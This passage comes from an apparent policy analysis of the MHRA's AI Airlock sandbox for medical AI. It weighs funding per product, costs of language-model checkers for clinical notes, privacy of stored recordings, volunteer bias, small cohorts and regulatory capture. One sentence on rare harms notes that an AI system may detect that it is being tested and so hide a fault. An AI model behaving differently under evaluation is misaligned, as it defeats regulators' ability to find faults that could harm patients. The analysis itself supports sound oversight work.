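The MHRA announced in April 2026 that the Department of Health and Social Care had given the AI Airlock £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, or £3.6 million in total. If the programme took seven products a year, as it did in its second phase, that would be about £171,000 per product. This figure excludes the time of the firms and outside experts, but it includes money spent on lessons that help companies outside the programme.

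Whether the Airlock is worth its cost depends largely on those wider lessons. If preventing a harmful note is worth £2,000, the programme has to prevent 600 a year to cover its funding. Seven products in small trials are unlikely to do that. But TORTUS's tool alone handled at least 53,681 consultations in one week, or about 2.8 million a year at that rate. If the Airlock's guidance prevented one harmful note in every 4,700 of those consultations, that would cover the programme's funding, though nobody has measured whether the guidance prevents any.

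Ahern raises a related concern, that sandboxes use a lot of staff to help a few selected firms, while an advice service could help many more. An advice service is probably better value when a firm only wants to know which rules apply, but it can't replace a trial for finding out how a product behaves.

Neither Airlock evaluation gives a cost for the firms' time. Participants in the second phase asked for less administration and a clearer idea of how much time they would need to commit. Cost also limited the tests. AutoMedica, for example, postponed a planned comparison of its answers because running GPT-4o was too expensive.

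#### Language models as checkers

Having a language model read every note can be surprisingly cheap. TORTUS AI reported what several OpenAI models cost when they sorted its 493 simulated consultations by medical specialty. The company later ran this kind of sorting on 53,681 real consultations over seven days. The last column applies each model's price per note to that number:

| Model | Total for 493 notes | Price per note | Estimate for 53,681 notes |
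|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.58 | 0.0073 | 390 |
| GPT-5 | 1.45 | 0.0029 | 158 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.33 | 0.0027 | 145 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 27 |

The costs are probably in US dollars, since OpenAI charges in dollars, but the company's chapter in the MHRA's case study report doesn't state a currency. One passage gives the number of consultations as 492, which doesn't change the rounded results. At $145 a week, GPT-5.2 would cost about $7,500 a year.

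Sorting notes by specialty is simpler than finding invented content. TORTUS's scope-drift judge received the full note and transcript for each unsupported piece of text. If an average note has 40 pieces and 3 percent lack support, the judge runs 1.2 times per note. At the GPT-5.2 prices for reading notes and transcripts, that comes to roughly $420 a week. This excludes the judge's written reasons and the earlier step of comparing every piece of text with the transcript. Running four versions of the tool in shadow mode, as TORTUS did, would multiply the cost.

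Even so, people are likely to be the larger expense. The hospital still needs a clinician to check the judge, and reviewing 100 notes a week at five minutes each takes more than eight hours. That time would probably cost more than having the judge check all 53,681 notes.

#### Storage, privacy and delay

Storage is cheap by comparison. A ten-minute recording at modest sound quality takes up about 2.4 megabytes, so a year of recordings at TORTUS's weekly rate would fill about 6.7 terabytes. At two US cents per gigabyte a month, a typical cloud storage price, keeping them would cost around $130 a month.

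The greater drawback is the risk to patients if someone steals 2.8 million recordings of medical consultations. TORTUS AI limits this risk by deleting the notes flagged in its quality checks once someone has reviewed them, or after 14 days at the latest. But if a patient discovers an error a month later, the company can no longer compare the note with what was said. Hospitals that want to investigate harms discovered later have to accept the greater privacy risk of keeping records longer, at least for a random sample of cases.

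Testing also delays the benefits of a good product. If a tool saves doctors 30 seconds on each of a hospital's 1,000 weekly notes, postponing its launch by six months loses them about 217 hours. Most hospitals would probably accept that to prevent one serious injury. Delay is more harmful for a tool that detects strokes faster than doctors do, because patients may die in the meantime. A regulator could let a few hospitals use such a tool early under close review, instead of keeping it in shadow mode for longer.

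### Are volunteers like other firms?

Critics doubt that a voluntary scheme can reveal much about the wider market, and the mix of applicants to the Airlock supports that doubt. In the second phase, 76 percent of the 51 applications came from micro and small enterprises, and 68 percent concerned products at the prototype or pre-clinical stage. Only 14 percent, or about seven, were for products already on the market. The pilot also favoured firms that were ready to start testing, with data and test sites available. The Nottingham team found that the selected firms were already well advanced in their thinking about regulation.

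A regulator can still learn a lot from volunteers, depending on what it wants to find out. TORTUS's results are good evidence that tools like its own can invent content and that a filter may reduce the problem, but they are a poor guide to how often other companies' tools do this. Any company that sells a similar tool now has reason to check for the same fault.

Regulators can also reduce the bias. When a scheme has more suitable applicants than places, they could choose by lottery and track both those admitted and those turned away. The MHRA's seven places a year are too few for a firm conclusion, but after several years it could compare how many serious incidents each group reported. It would have to inspect a random sample of products on the market to learn about firms that never apply.

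### Can small cohorts find rare harms?

The earlier calculations of how many cases a trial needs to detect a rare error also apply to how many products a regulator needs to examine. If one in 20 products on the market has a serious hidden fault, a random sample of seven has a 70 percent chance of including no faulty products. A regulator would need a sample of 59 for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Firms that suspect a fault are less likely to volunteer, so a real cohort would probably be less likely to include a faulty product than a random sample of the same size. Even when a faulty product enters, the trial may miss the fault, especially if the AI system detects that it is being tested.

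Supporters can reply that sandboxes were never meant to find every faulty product. Seven products are enough to discover that a rule is unclear or that a common test doesn't work, and what regulators learn can then apply to hundreds of others. That is a good reason to run a sandbox, but a small cohort without incidents is only weak evidence that the wider market is safe. Regulators still need incident reports from every provider, including those that never took part in a trial.

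More cases help only if someone is counting the right events. Waymo's cars had driven about 100 million miles by the summer of 2025, a scale no hospital trial could match, yet outside cameras revealed the school bus violations.

### Does working together soften the regulator?

A regulator that spends months helping a company may become reluctant to criticise it. The more serious form of this problem is what economists call regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sandboxes create some of the conditions for capture because their staff work closely with a few firms, their funding may depend on the scheme looking successful, and the firms can choose not to return. Agencies that compete for applicants may also relax their supervision to attract them. Ahern describes an "undeniable tension" between promoting innovation and controlling risk in financial sandboxes.

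The Airlock gives some grounds for concern, but no evidence that the MHRA has treated a participant leniently. Its evaluations put a lot of weight on the satisfaction of the people involved, and the MHRA's funding announcement includes praise for the programme from the chief executive of TORTUS AI, whose product the agency regulates. A company may be satisfied because it received good advice, so its praise doesn't settle whether the agency was lenient.

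Keeping a distance from a company also carries risks, because an agency with no technical contact may not know which questions to ask. Regulators didn't get better information as a result of the "us versus them" attitude at Cruise. Close contact can help a regulator notice an evasive answer, provided its staff understand the system and can examine the original data.

The agency can keep that benefit and reduce the risk by having one team advise the firm during the trial and another, with access to the same logs, decide on penalties or later approvals. An outside evaluator could check a random sample of cases for serious errors that the advisers had overlooked. Someone outside the agency should also check any scheme that has run for several years without stopping a trial, although it may have chosen its firms well.
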